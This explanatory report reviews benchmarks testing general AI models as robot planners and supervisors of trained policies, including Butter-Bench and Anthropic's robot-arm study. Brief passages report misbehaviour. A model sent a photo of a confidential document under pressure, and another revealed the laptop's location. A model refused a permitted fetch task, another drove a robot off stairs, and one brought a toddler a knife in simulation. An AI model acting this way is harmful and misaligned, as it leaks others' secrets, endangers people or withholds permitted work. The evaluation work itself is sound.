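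It would be surprising if models understood motor commands better than descriptions of motion, and the answer options may explain their higher scores on the commands. Each wrong option was an altered copy of the correct list of numbers, with signs reversed, the largest value removed or values moved to the wrong place. In a published example, one wrong option has 20.4 in the gripper's place, where the true value is 0.46, so a model can reject it without looking at the pictures. On two datasets, Claude Opus 4 chose the correct list 72% and 74% of the time but named the action correctly only 44% and 52% of the time. When the numbers were in the question and the options were pictures, it scored 30% and 36%, not far above chance. The drop in scores from named actions to descriptions of motion looks real, but the higher scores on motor commands probably don't reflect better understanding.

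This drop matters less for a planner that outputs "pick up the cup", since the models did best at that level, than for one that uses direct control or sends a steerable VLA commands like "move left", which has to work at the level where they did worst.

In one comparison, six models named the action correctly 80% of the time from wrist-camera pictures and 57% of the time from outside-camera pictures. Adding the outside view to the wrist view did not help (77%). Models also explained a finished movement more accurately than they predicted the result of a new one, by about 4 points on average and by 10 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. For a planner, explaining resembles checking whether a step has worked, while predicting is closer to choosing the next step.

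Bao and colleagues also examined a sample of Gemini's mistakes. For named actions, 59% were perception errors. In one, a chocolate bar hidden in the first picture was visible in the second, and the model concluded that the robot had just placed it there. For motor commands, most mistakes were in reasoning about space and movement, even when the model had read the pictures correctly.

### Marking a plan

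None of these tests asks for a whole plan, and plans are harder to mark because several different ones can be right. *RoboBench* (Luo, Fan and colleagues, 2025) criticises the usual methods. Multiple choice gives the model a finished plan to recognise, whereas a robot's planner has to produce one. Text-similarity measures such as BLEU, which counts the word sequences that two texts share, score wording without checking whether the plan would work. They would rate "put the cup in the drawer, then close it" as very similar to "close the drawer, then put the cup in it", which can't be done. A language model asked for an overall grade may reject a valid plan because it differs from the reference.

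Their alternative represents a plan as a set of steps, each with a skill, an object and any details, plus a record of which steps must come before others. A language model then scores the plan in two parts, each worth up to 10 points, rounded down. It counts how many reference steps appear in the plan, and it works through the plan in text to check which of the required changes would happen.

Suppose the robot has to put an apple in a closed drawer and shut it. The reference has four steps: open the drawer, pick up the apple, put it in and close the drawer. A plan that leaves out the last step gets 7 points for containing three of the four steps and 6 points for achieving two of the three required changes (drawer open, apple inside, drawer closed). The total is 13 out of 20, or 65%. Scores from this method correlated at 0.83 with human judgements of the same plans, compared with 0.73 for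 a language model's overall grade.

RoboBench has 6,092 questions, most about planning. The rest, on perception, affordances and the causes of failures, are multiple choice. A revised version covers 18 models, including several from 2026. In the table, "affordances" means choosing where to grip, how to move or where to stand. "Causes of failed movements" means identifying what went wrong when a robot failed, and "step finished?" is a yes-or-no question about a single-armed robot. Scores are percentages.

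| Model | Perception | Affordances | Causes of failed movements | Long plans | Step finished? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 74.3 | 82.6 | 47.3 | 54.5 | 71.4 |
| GPT-4o (November 2024) | 45.4 | 44.4 | 31.8 | 73.5 | 60.0 |
| GPT-5.4 (2026) | 56.2 | 46.4 | 26.5 | 70.9 | 67.9 |
| GPT-5.4 without images | 27.1 | 25.6 | 11.9 | 73.7 | 52.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (2026) | 62.6 | 65.3 | 14.6 | 75.5 | 65.1 |
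| Gemini 3.1 Pro (2026) | 67.3 | 85.7 | 25.2 | 70.7 | 64.6 |

All of these models are older than GPT-6 Astra, but Gemini 3.1 Pro had passed the human score on affordances and was 7 points short of it on perception. Questions about failed movements remained hard for every model from the large companies. People trained in robotics answered fewer than half of those questions correctly, so the pictures may often lack enough information.

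The strangest scores are for long plans, where GPT-5.4 did slightly better without images than with them, and both scores were far above the human one. Luo and colleagues cite the results without images as proof that RoboBench can't be solved from language alone. Their argument holds for perception and affordances, where those results were close to guessing, but it fails for long plans. When the instruction states the goal, a model can write a sensible plan without seeing the kitchen. Images did help with indirect requests such as "I'm thirsty", where GPT-5.4 scored 50.8% with them and 38.5% without.

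The marking may also explain why people scored so low. Extra steps don't lower the first part of the mark, and a longer, more thorough list has more chances to match the reference. People corrected the reference steps, but Gemini drafted them, which probably favours plans written in the style of a language model.

Checking whether a step is finished is closer to what a planner does repeatedly during a job. GPT-5, released in 2025, had the best score for a single-armed robot, at 75.8%. If errors were independent, a planner that accurate would judge every step of an eight-command job correctly only 11% of the time.

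### Whether the scores predict success

Luo and colleagues compared question scores with robot success for eight open VLMs, which they trained further to output movements and tested on two simulated benchmarks. On CALVIN, which measures how many of five tasks in a row a robot completes, success correlated strongly with scores on questions about objects (0.884). On LIBERO-10, success had essentially no correlation with the same scores (0.011).

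The result on CALVIN also depends heavily on which models are in the sample. Two of the eight were versions of Google's PaliGemma, which did badly on both the questions and the robot tasks. Among the other six, all Qwen models, the published scores give a correlation of about −0.2 between the two. The questions separated the PaliGemma models from the stronger Qwen models, but did not predict which Qwen models would do better on the robot tasks. The experiment also tested the models as low-level policies, so it provides only indirect evidence about planning.

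Zhao and colleagues ran a more direct check with a real robot arm. Eight VLMs made three attempts at each of seven tasks that were not in ManipBench, such as putting an apple in the box that fits it best. Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded in 18 of its 21 attempts, o1 in 15, GPT-4o in 14 and the weakest model in 2. The correlation between question scores and success was 0.889, but with only eight models, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.5 to 0.98. The table also gives one model's total as 8 successes, although its results on the seven tasks add up to 11.

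The robot tasks were very similar in form to the questions. Software found the objects and marked the points, the model chose a point and a grid square, and the software carried out the movement. The results show that performance on pictures carries over to a real table when the model's job stays the same. The tasks didn't test whether a model can decide what the options are, notice a failed grasp and try again.

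The correlations for different question types suggest that the scores partly measure how capable a model is in general. The two-step questions about gripping points and final squares are the closest in form to the robot's task, and their correlations with success were 0.43, 0.61 and 0.81 on the three datasets. General knowledge questions about cloth had a higher correlation, 0.92, even though the published example, about which action would not produce a fold, can be answered without a picture. Four of the seven robot tasks involved cloth, which may partly explain the higher correlation.

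Two of those cloth tasks began from the same arrangement. In one, the instruction was to move the cloth slightly to the right while keeping it flat, by lifting the rightmost corner and dragging it. The eight models succeeded in 17 of 24 attempts. In the other, the instruction gave the goal but not the method, and they succeeded in 1 of 24. The models could find the corner when a person gave them the plan, but they almost never worked out the plan themselves.

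GPT-4o does well on question tests but still plans badly. It scored 73.5% on RoboBench's long plans, above Gemini 3.1 Pro, yet only 30% of its commands in Hi Robot were correct. Its much lower perception score, 45.4%, was a better indication of how it would perform in Hi Robot.

Models that do poorly on the questions can also plan well, at least after further training. The successful planner in Hi Robot started as PaliGemma, which got only 17% of RoboBench's object questions right. MemER's planner started as Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which scored 32.2% on perception, compared with 60.8% for GPT-5. After further training, MemER's planner was far more accurate than GPT-5 on the recorded object searches. Luo and colleagues tested the original models, not the trained planners, so the training may have raised the planners' scores on the questions too. Or the planners may have learned only the objects, camera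 views and commands of their own jobs, and would still fail most of the questions.

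## Butter-Bench: testing the planner without the arm

Butter-Bench tests planners on a real robot that has no arm, so clumsy grasps can't affect their scores. Question tests avoid the same problem by leaving out the robot entirely. In October 2025, Andon Labs, a company that tests AI models in real-world jobs such as running a vending machine, gave six models control of a small wheeled robot in an office and asked them to find and deliver butter. The best model succeeded in 40% of its attempts, while people steering the same robot with the same tools succeeded in 95%.

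Robot makers rarely use the largest models as planners. Figure, which builds humanoid robots, uses a model with 7 billion parameters in its Helix system, small enough to keep delays short. In *Butter-Bench*, Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues (2025) argue that small planners are good enough for now because movement is the harder part of tasks such as unloading a dishwasher or folding clothes. Planning should matter more as low-level policies improve, and the strongest general models give a rough upper limit on how well a planner can currently do.

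### The robot and its tools

The robot was a TurtleBot 4, a round base about the size of a robot vacuum cleaner, with a camera and a laser scanner. Its standard software builds a map, tracks the robot's position, plans paths and avoids obstacles. People put things on its tray and take them off.

The model worked in a loop. It received the latest observations, reasoned in text and called one tool, and the robot carried out the call. The tools let it:

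- drive a given distance, rotate by a given angle, or wait;
- leave the charging dock, return to it, and check the battery;
- take a photo;
- view the map, which had a grid drawn over it, and navigate to a pair of coordinates;
- exchange messages and pictures with people on Slack, a workplace chat service.

The harness also supplied a picture and a marked map at the start and end of every movement, and a picture every second in between. The navigation tool found its own path, but the model had to judge distances and angles itself when it used the drive and rotate tools.

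For the human baseline, three people who did not know the tasks or the building's layout beforehand operated the robot through a web page with the same tools the models had. Their results help in interpreting the models' failures, because if a person can do a task with these pictures and commands, the camera, map and wheels are probably good enough for it.

### Six tasks and their scores

Five of the tasks each test one part of a delivery, and the sixth is a whole delivery.

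- Search. The request was "Some boxes got dropped off near the exit. Can you find them?" The robot had to go from its dock to the exit marked on the map and then move up close to the boxes.
- Infer. The robot stood near three packages, and the model had to tell the user which one probably contained butter. The answer was a paper grocery bag with a label about keeping its contents cold.
- Absence. A user asked for the butter but was not at the desk marked on the map. The model passed if it noticed this and either asked where the user was or kept looking.
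- Wait. The robot had to deliver the butter and go back to charge. The model passed if it waited for the user to take the butter, or told the user that it would.
- Plan. The robot had to take the butter to the kitchen, but each navigation command could cover at most 4 metres, so the model had to split the route into stages.
- Whole job. The request was "Pass the butter". The robot had to go to the kitchen, get confirmation of the pick-up, take the butter to a marked place, get confirmation again and return to its dock, all within 15 minutes. The 4-metre limit did not apply.

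Each model had five attempts at each task. The team cleared the model's context between tasks and started the robot from the same position. Success rates were as follows, in percent:

| Model | Search | Infer | Absence | Wait | Plan | Whole job | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100 | 40 | 0 | 20 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 20 | 60 | 40 | 37 |
| GPT-5 | 60 | 60 | 0 | 20 | 0 | 40 | 30 |
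| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 100 | 40 | 0 | 0 | 20 | 0 | 27 |
| Grok 4 | 20 | 80 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 40 | 23 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0 | 40 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| Three human operators | 100 | 100 | 100 | 67 | 100 | 100 | 95 |

On each task, 20 points is a single attempt, so the order of the leading models means little. Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded in 12 of 30 attempts, Claude Opus 4.1 in 11 and GPT-5 in 9. The gap between the models and the human operators is far too large to be chance, even with so few people. The human score on the Wait task is less certain, because Sharrock and colleagues give it as 67%, 50% and 100% in different places. Only 67%, or two of three operators, fits the human average of 95%.

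Together, the six models did worst on Absence (0 successes in 30 attempts), Wait (3) and Plan (6). The Infer scores are weaker than they look, because guessing among three packages would be right a third of the time.

The whole job was in some ways easier than its parts. Grok 4 never passed the Wait task but completed the whole job twice, even though that job includes two confirmations. With so few attempts, this could be chance. The pass criteria for the whole job also leave out some of what the separate tasks test, such as working out which package holds the butter or noticing that the user has gone.

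### Three failed attempts

In one attempt at the Infer task, Claude Opus 4.1 took a photo and correctly listed a small purple box, a cardboard box and a paper bag. To get a better view of the bag, it turned the robot 45° to the right, which took the packages out of frame. It then turned the robot 90° left twice, instead of the 45° needed to bring them back, so the robot ended up facing 135° away from its starting direction. The model's next output included "I'm lost!" and a plan to return to the dock, and it never answered the question.

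The model had already identified the right bag as the likely one, and could have recovered by adding up its own turns. GPT-5 drove forward 20 cm, read the label and answered. Sharrock and colleagues note that collecting more information when unsure is usually good behaviour, although the scoring counts an abandoned search as a failure.

Grok 4 failed a Wait attempt much faster. It sent the message "Butter delivered at your location!" and six seconds later, before anyone could reply, ordered the robot back to its dock. The robot has no arm, so the delivery isn't complete until someone takes the butter off the tray. Grok 4 treated arrival as the end of the task, much as GPT-4o moved on to the next step too early in Hi Robot.

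The Wait task is also the one that a human operator failed. The request never mentions waiting, and the system prompt told the model to ask questions only when a task required it. The pass criterion was fairly generous, though. In its one success, Claude Opus 4.1 passed by telling the user that the robot would leave once the butter had been taken, even though its reasoning was to wait "a brief moment" and then go.

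The Plan failures came from reading the map badly. The kitchen was around a corner, so a sensible first stage would end in open space near the corner. Gemini 2.5 Pro instead chose points on a straight line between the robot and the kitchen, ignoring the walls. When a command failed, it tried another point in the same direction. The failed commands still moved the robot a little, and sometimes it drifted around the corner until the kitchen was less than 4 metres away and one more command could reach it. Sharrock and colleagues attributed Claude Opus 4.1's 60% on this task to this kind of luck.

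This weakness matters less for a robot whose navigation software can plan a whole route. The team had first imposed the 4-metre limit on a single long job, but the models rarely got past the navigation, so the team couldn't test the later steps. Without the limit, three of the six models passed every Search attempt.

Some models also misjudged what their robot could do. Before the prompt explained that the robot had wheels, models tried to drive it down stairs. Even afterwards, they often failed to distinguish stairs from ramps, and one model drove the robot over the edge while moving closer to photograph some stairs as a warning. Llama 4 Maverick instead underestimated its robot, refusing to fetch butter because it had no arms, although its prompt mentioned the tray.

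### What the robot-tuned model can show

Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, which Google tuned for embodied reasoning, averaged 27% on Butter-Bench, while the general-purpose Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 40%. Sharrock and colleagues conclude that this kind of tuning does not improve performance on the benchmark.

The result is surprising because the tuning covered relevant skills. Google DeepMind's report *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) lists task planning, spatial reasoning and estimating task progress among them. In Google's system, the model plans the high-level steps and decides when each has succeeded. Yet in Butter-Bench it failed all five attempts at the Wait task, which requires judging whether a delivery is complete.

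However, this comparison can't isolate the effect of the tuning. Google had not said which Gemini model it started from, and Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 answers about as fast as Gemini 2.5 Flash, a smaller model than Pro. If Google started from Flash, the tuning may have helped a good deal and still left the model behind Pro. A fair test would compare the same model before and after tuning.

The difference is also only four attempts in 30, which could easily be chance. Both models passed every Search attempt, so that task left no room for improvement, and luck affected the Plan scores. Three of the tuned model's five failures on the whole job came from asking too many clarifying questions, even though the prompt discouraged this. That is a problem with how the model handles instructions and conversation, and a different prompt might fix it. The result is a reason not to assume that a robot-tuned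 model will plan better for a delivery robot, but it is weak evidence about the value of physical-world training.

### How far the results carry over to manipulation

Butter-Bench separates planning from dexterity well, because the movements are simple and the human operators show that the tools work. However, its pass rates do not show whether a model failed at seeing or at deciding. For example, all the models failed the Absence task, which Sharrock and colleagues attribute to a lack of awareness of social cues. A model might also have failed because it did not recognise an empty desk.

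A test of the robot under pressure raised the same problem. The team ran the battery low, made the models think the charger was broken, and offered to fix it in return for a picture of a confidential document on somebody's laptop. Claude Opus 4.1 sent a picture, but it may not have understood the document was confidential. GPT-5 refused to share the text on the screen but told the user exactly where the open laptop was.

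Some of the failures should carry over to robots with arms. Any planner has to notice when a step is unfinished or the scene is not as expected, such as when butter is still on a tray or a gripper has closed on nothing. The memory tests by Jedlicki and colleagues support this, since GPT-4o trailed human players by a similar margin there even though the simulator carried out each skill.

The Plan task has less to do with manipulation, because reading a floor map over several metres is different from judging whether a cup is within reach. Only the Infer task is about objects, and it mostly requires reading a label. No task involves choosing a grip, allowing for an object's weight or noticing that something has slipped, so a model could pass all of Butter-Bench and still be unable to handle objects at a kitchen counter. GPT-6 Astra's results on *LLM4Robot-Bench* (2026) show how much of the difficulty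 comes from physical contact. It succeeded in 80% of real-world attempts at household tasks that mainly required choosing a contact point and lining things up. Its success rate fell to 47.6% on tasks that also required controlling force, and to 0% on tasks that required coordinated changes of grip as well.

### Later models

There seem to be no published Butter-Bench scores for models released in 2026, so it's unclear how much of the 55-point gap to the human operators remains. Related tests suggest that the spatial part of that gap has shrunk. In Andon Labs' *Blueprint-Bench 2*, a model draws an apartment's floor plan from about 20 photos and is scored on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Gemini 4 Carbon scores 0.586, the same as the human baseline, though that baseline covered only 12 of the 50 apartments. GPT-6 Astra scores 0.497. Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6, a later version of the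 robot-tuned model, does no better than chance. The leaderboard includes none of the six Butter-Bench models, so it can't show how far they were from today's.

Models have also become better at operating robots through code. *Project Fetch* (Ilie, Freeman and Troy, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.1 could not operate a robot dog by itself in August 2025 because it got stuck connecting to the machine. Less than a year later, Claude Opus 4.7 worked alone and did every task that human teams had completed, about 20 times faster than the fastest team.

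Another Andon Labs test, Drone-Bench, has models write software that flies a drone through an office to find and follow a person. Anthropic's *Project Pilot* reports that Claude Fable 5 beat a baseline built by people using coding agents on every part of the test except building a map from video, which was one of five. On the real drone, it mistook a wall for a doorway and flew into it. Bloj's *Le dernier modèle d'OpenAI peut opérer un drone pour «surveiller» des individus* (2026) reports that in September 2026 GPT-6 Astra became the first model to pass the benchmark.

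None of these tests covers waiting for somebody or noticing that they have gone. The closest recent evidence on judgement around people comes from *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, 2026), which tested five recent Claude models in six everyday scenarios, first as text and then with control of a simulated robot. The models nearly always behaved well in the text versions. When they controlled the robot, they often misread their surroundings, and Claude Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 simulations. The team designed the scenarios to bring out failures, so the rates are a poor guide to how often such failures would happen in a real home.

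## Claude models supervising a trained robot policy

Unlike Butter-Bench, *Claude plays robotics*, which Anthropic published in July 2026, included a robot arm. Berman and colleagues had twelve models control a simulated arm, either directly or by supervising a VLA. Under direct control, the best model completed 5.5% of its attempts at a set of kitchen tasks. The models did far better as supervisors, but on tasks the VLA had trained for, none matched the VLA working alone. On three new tasks that the VLA always failed, the strongest supervisors sometimes succeeded.

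Six of the twelve models were Anthropic's own, and the others came from OpenAI, Google, Moonshot and Alibaba. All are older than GPT-6 Astra. Claude Mythos Preview was the strongest overall. Each interface used the same prompt template for every model, with no tuning for particular models.

### The arm under direct control

The tasks came from LIBERO, where a typical instruction is "put the plate on the stove". The standard test has 40 tasks in four suites of ten, and each model attempted every task five times, for a total of 200 attempts.

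For each movement, the model output a list of seven numbers, like the motor commands in ActionEQA. It then received a new image and the gripper's force readings. It did not receive the objects' coordinates, so it had to find the plate in the image, estimate its distance and convert that into a command.

Mythos Preview succeeded in 11 of 200 attempts (5.5%), so its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 10%. Many models never succeeded, but the newer Claude models made more progress before failing. Claude Opus 4.6 was much more likely than Opus 4 or Opus 4.1 to reach the right object, touch it and grasp it. It also touched and grasped objects more often than Mythos Preview did, but completed fewer tasks because it made more mistakes and corrections. A progress score that rewards contact can therefore rank two models differently than a success rate does.

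The models' response time had less effect here than in the tests with legged robots. In those tests, the team paused the simulator while the models computed, so the scores are an upper limit. Here the team let the simulator run, because an arm fixed to its base can stay still until the model responds. The delay would still matter in a kitchen, since a call with one or two images usually took 5 to 15 seconds without extra reasoning. At 10 seconds per movement, an attempt with 200 movements would take over half an hour.

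### Supervising MolmoAct

The VLA in the supervised tests was MolmoAct, an open model with 7 billion parameters from the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington. It takes an image and an instruction and predicts first a coarse depth map of the scene, then a path of up to five points for the gripper to follow across the image, and finally the movement itself (Lee, Duan and colleagues, 2025, *MolmoAct*).

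The team fine-tuned MolmoAct on about 50 LIBERO demonstrations per task, and it then completed 86.6% of attempts on the four LIBERO suites. That score is weak evidence of how well it would handle unfamiliar tasks. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out in *LIBERO-PRO* that LIBERO's test tasks have the same instructions, objects and scenes as the training demonstrations, with only slight differences in the objects' starting positions.

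In the supervised tests, the general-purpose model could accept, edit or replace each movement that MolmoAct proposed, and could also change MolmoAct's instruction. Every model, including the older ones, was far more successful this way than under direct control. Yet every supervised system did substantially worse than MolmoAct alone on the 40 tasks, even though a supervisor that accepted every proposal would have matched it.

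Some of this penalty comes from how good MolmoAct already was. If it succeeds 87% of the time, a supervisor can add to the score only by rescuing the other 13% of attempts, and each time it intervenes it may spoil one of the 87%. Suppose it ruins a share *d* of the attempts that would have succeeded and rescues a share *r* of those that would have failed. The combined success rate is then

0.87 × (1 − *d*) + 0.13 × *r*

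This equals 0.87 only when *r* is nearly seven times *d*, so a supervisor that ruins one in ten good attempts has to rescue two in three bad ones to break even.

Small risks also add up over an attempt. If each command carries a 0.5% chance of a "correction" that spoils the attempt, only 37% of attempts get through 200 commands without one. A bad correction may also make MolmoAct's later proposals worse, because MolmoAct learned from successful demonstrations and the correction can leave the arm in a position that none of them contained.

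Although Mythos Preview was the strongest model, it scored below Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 on the familiar tasks and so had a larger penalty. Berman and colleagues say this happened because it too often overrode MolmoAct's proposals when accepting them would have worked.

### Follow rate

To find out where the penalty came from, Berman and colleagues measured each supervisor's follow rate, the share of commands in which it passed on all seven of MolmoAct's proposed numbers unchanged. On the familiar tasks, Claude models generally had higher follow rates than GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1, and Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 had the highest.

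A supervisor may have a high follow rate on familiar tasks because it judged the proposals to be good or because it accepts whatever it receives. MolmoAct is usually right on these tasks, so both kinds of supervisor behave the same way and get similar scores. They differ only when MolmoAct is wrong, because a supervisor with judgment should then follow it much less often.

The team therefore needed tasks that MolmoAct would fail, and wrote three for scenes from the LIBERO-Goal suite. MolmoAct completed none of them in the baseline trials. On these tasks, Opus 4.5, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 followed MolmoAct much less than the older supervisors did, while Opus 4, Opus 4.1 and GPT-5.4 still followed it fairly closely. Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 followed it about as often as they had on tasks it could do, and they did worse on the new tasks than Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. Berman and colleagues conclude that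 the two models' deference was largely indiscriminate.

This is a sensible test, but the follow rate is a crude measure. It counts a one-millimetre shift of the gripper the same as a move to the other side of the table, and it does not record whether a deviation helped. Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 recognised the policy's failures more often than they corrected them.

Mythos Preview's results are the hardest to interpret. It overrode MolmoAct too much on familiar tasks but was the most successful supervisor on new ones. A model that had become better at controlling the arm, but no better at telling good proposals from bad, would produce the same pattern. To test this, one could save the simulator's state at each override, then run the attempt once with the supervisor's movement and once with MolmoAct's, and measure the share of overrides that improved the outcome.

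### Why the VLA failed the new tasks

The three new tasks kept the scenes from the LIBERO-Goal suite and changed the goal, so MolmoAct did not have to work in an unfamiliar kitchen. It had trained on that suite and completed 87.6% of its attempts there. All ten tasks in the suite share the same objects in the same arrangement and differ only in what the robot has to do (*LIBERO*, 2023).

Several studies of other VLAs suggest why this is so difficult. Zhou and colleagues replaced the instruction "Pick up the salad dressing and place it in the basket" with a string of random letters, and the arm still reached for the salad dressing. When they removed the bottle, the arm closed its gripper where the bottle usually stood. A policy could put a bowl on the stove or turn the stove on when asked to do either alone, but it failed when one instruction asked for both.

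In *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) recorded where six VLAs first closed the gripper when the scene was familiar but the request named a different object. Three went to the place they had learned for that scene, almost regardless of the new instruction. The other three, all from the π family, mostly went to where the newly named object had been in training, although it was now somewhere else. In π0.5, the part of the network that processes the object's name attended to the correct position in the image, but a more direct link from the instruction to the movement usually overrode it.

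The same problem affects new combinations of practised skills. *Same Scene, Different Task* (Yang, Na et al., 2026) gives the example of a policy that has learned to put a yellow cube on a yellow plate and a green cube on a green plate. When asked to put the yellow cube on the green plate, the policy may instead do one of the tasks it has learned, because the picture alone was often enough to predict the task during training.

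None of these three studies tested MolmoAct, but *Harness VLA* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists it at 0% on LIBERO-Goal tasks with changed instructions, which agrees with Anthropic's baseline. On the new tasks, MolmoAct therefore probably kept proposing smooth movements towards some other goal, and the supervisor had to notice this from a list of seven numbers and an image.

### What the strongest supervisors added

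Opus 4.5, Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 did better than MolmoAct alone on the new tasks, but only Mythos Preview solved a significant portion of them. Berman and colleagues call the strongest models' contribution a "small uplift".

MolmoAct never succeeded on these tasks by itself, so a supervisor had no successful attempts to spoil and any success counts as an improvement. The sample was small, with 12 attempts at each of the three tasks, or 36 per model. Against a policy with no successes in 36 attempts, a supervisor needs about six before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. The result is good evidence that Mythos Preview can sometimes get an arm through a task that neither it nor the VLA was trained for, but weak evidence about how much the other models add. It can't show how often the same thing would happen on other kinds of tasks.

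A supervisor that performs worse than its own VLA on routine work could still be useful. In *Robot-Use Agents*, MIT researcher Phillip Isola (2026) accepts that robots controlled by general models perform far worse than dedicated systems. He is interested in how quickly the ability to control robots could spread, because engineers do not need to tune a general model running in the cloud to each robot. He cites Anthropic's study as one sign that older doubts about such models are weakening, and lists delay and unreliability among the remaining limits.

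The penalty on familiar tasks may also depend on when the supervisor intervenes. Harness VLA uses a coding agent as the planner and π0.5 as the VLA. The agent moves the gripper near the target with scripted motions, then hands over to the VLA for brief contact, such as the grasp. It checks the result afterwards instead of reviewing each movement, and may reposition the arm and try again. With Claude Code as the planner, this system completed 96.0% of 400 attempts on the standard LIBERO tasks, against 95.3% for the same VLA alone, so there was no penalty.

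On eight sets of altered LIBERO tasks, the same system averaged 82.4%, compared with 50.0% for the VLA alone. Most of these gains relied on practice, in which the agent had already solved one version of each task, with permission to reset the scene, and saved the successful steps. Without those notes, it scored 79% on LIBERO-Goal tasks with changed instructions, compared with 45% for the VLA alone. When objects had swapped places, it scored only 31%, below the VLA's 42%. Without notes, the planner evidently helps more with identifying the object the user wants than with reaching it in a new position.

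Harness VLA also differs from Anthropic's set-up in its VLA, its access to measured depth and its library of motions, so the comparison does not prove that reviewing every movement caused the penalty. It does show that a Claude-based planner can direct a VLA on familiar tasks without reducing the VLA's performance.

### Testing vision with extra aids

A model controlling a robot directly could fail because it misreads the image or because it reads the image correctly but chooses a poor movement. To separate these possibilities, Berman and colleagues changed the visual information the models received. If adding information raises the success rate, the lack of it was limiting the model. If the success rate stays the same, either the model didn't need the information or it couldn't use it in that form.

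For the arm, the team tried three aids on ten of the 40 tasks, with five attempts at each:

- a depth map, which shows distance as colour;
- a segmentation overlay, which marks out and labels each object;
- a cursor, a small red X on the gripper camera's image. The model could move the X and query which object was under it and how far away that point was.

The depth maps and segmentation overlays made little or no difference. The cursor greatly improved every model's success rate. Mythos Preview went from 3 successes in 50 attempts (6%) to 16 in 50 (32%), a gain very unlikely to be due to chance even with so few attempts.

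The depth map and the cursor both provide distances, so the different results probably come from the form of the information. To use the map, a model has to convert a patch of colour into a length. The cursor gives the name and distance of the object at a point the model chooses. The model must already know roughly where the object is in the picture to benefit from the cursor, which adds precision. The cursor also makes the task easier than it would be for a real robot, which would need a depth camera and separate software to name the object, both of which make mistakes.

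Later work supports the idea that models need distances in a form they can calculate with. *LIBERO-Agent* (Diao, Chen et al., 2026) gave newer models direct control of the same kind of arm and let them process the sensor data with their own code. Adding measured depth and the camera's position and optical settings raised success on ten short tasks by 20 percentage points for each of the three models tested this way, including Claude Opus 5 (from 10% to 30%) and Claude Fable 5.1 (from 0% to 20%). Each gain is only two tasks, but all three models improved, and a task counted only if the model completed it in all three attempts.

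The same study measured recognising an object separately from handling it. On ten tasks designed to test perception, where the physical action was simple, Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol each identified the right target 90% of the time, but Fable 5.1 completed 60% of the tasks and GPT-5.6 Sol only 10%. GPT-6 Astra was the only model to complete all ten.

### Words in place of pictures

In another test, Berman and colleagues gave the model controlling the arm a text description of the scene instead of an image. Gemini 3.1, the best of their models at answering questions about pictures, wrote the description.

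Older Claude models made more progress with a text description than with the image. A description omits a lot of information, such as the distance in centimetres when it says "the plate is to the left of the stove", so those models must have been getting even less from the image. Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 did slightly worse with text, which means they were getting information from the image that the description left out.

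When Gemini 3.1 controlled the arm, the model describing the scene and the model acting on the description had the same visual ability, so any loss in performance came from putting the scene into words. Gemini's performance dropped more than that of the two Claude models. For the older Claude models, the benefit of Gemini's better vision outweighed this loss, but for the newer ones it no longer did.

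This result shows that newer models extract more visual information than a paragraph can convey, but not that they see well enough to grasp objects. The gain from the cursor suggests that they still lack precise positions. Even with the cursor, 32% is far below what MolmoAct achieves from ordinary images after training, so better measurements would not close the whole gap.

### More reasoning, less history

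A larger reasoning budget made no major difference to any Claude model on the manipulation tasks, either under direct control or as a supervisor. This suggests that the models didn't fail because they chose movements hastily. The larger budget did affect GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1, and across all the models Berman and colleagues judged that extra reasoning seemed to hurt more than it helped. Calls to Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 at high reasoning typically took 15 to 60 seconds. Longer reasoning can't recover a distance that the model never read from the image, which may be why the cursor helped much more.

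The team also tested how much of an attempt's history the models used, by giving them shortened versions that kept only the first ten turns and either the last twelve or the last six. The team kept the opening turns because, without the first turn, models stopped following basic conventions and got stuck in loops.

With a shorter history, only Opus 4.6 became significantly worse over 200 attempts per condition. Some models improved, perhaps because a long record of failed movements had been confusing them. The team concludes that the models adapt mostly to the last few steps and don't build a strategy over the whole attempt. The shorter history also makes each call cheaper.

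LIBERO is a poor test of memory, though, because the current image usually shows everything needed to choose the next movement, such as whether the plate is in the gripper or on the stove. Cutting out the middle of the record should hurt performance substantially on memory tasks like those in RoboMME, where a robot has to recall which container was swapped.

### Keeping track of position

Tests with a four-legged robot produced a result very similar to the one with the cursor. A trained policy handled the walking, and the model sent it speeds and turning rates based on images from a forward camera. Across eleven navigation tasks, the team tried a crosshair on the image, a depth heatmap, a camera following behind the robot, and a "compass", which was the robot's heading in degrees, written as text next to each image.

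The compass helped with every model and setting tested, and it helped more than the other aids. The crosshair and the heatmap had little effect. The camera behind the robot raised Mythos Preview's score by 10.7 points out of 100 and Opus 4.7's by 5.8, but lowered Opus 4.6's by 3.6. As with the arm, one accurate number generally helped more than another image. The models seem to have trouble keeping track of the robot's position and heading, and the compass gives them the heading.

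In one task, the model had no camera and had to write every command before the robot moved, using a map of an L-shaped hallway. Models generally failed at first. Mythos Preview did well after one practice run, and the others improved more slowly. On a longer course, Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 failed every time, even with twenty practice runs. They had learned the commands for one hallway rather than a general way to work out position from a series of movements.

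The team saw the same weakness when they asked models to steer a real four-legged robot once around the office corridors using only its camera. Every model failed, whatever harness or extra help it had. Some missed the opening to a corridor as the robot passed it. Others turned too far or not far enough, lost track of their direction and went back the way they had come. In the simpler test of walking up to a table, xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast headed for the table's reflection in a glass door, and the team had to stop the robot.

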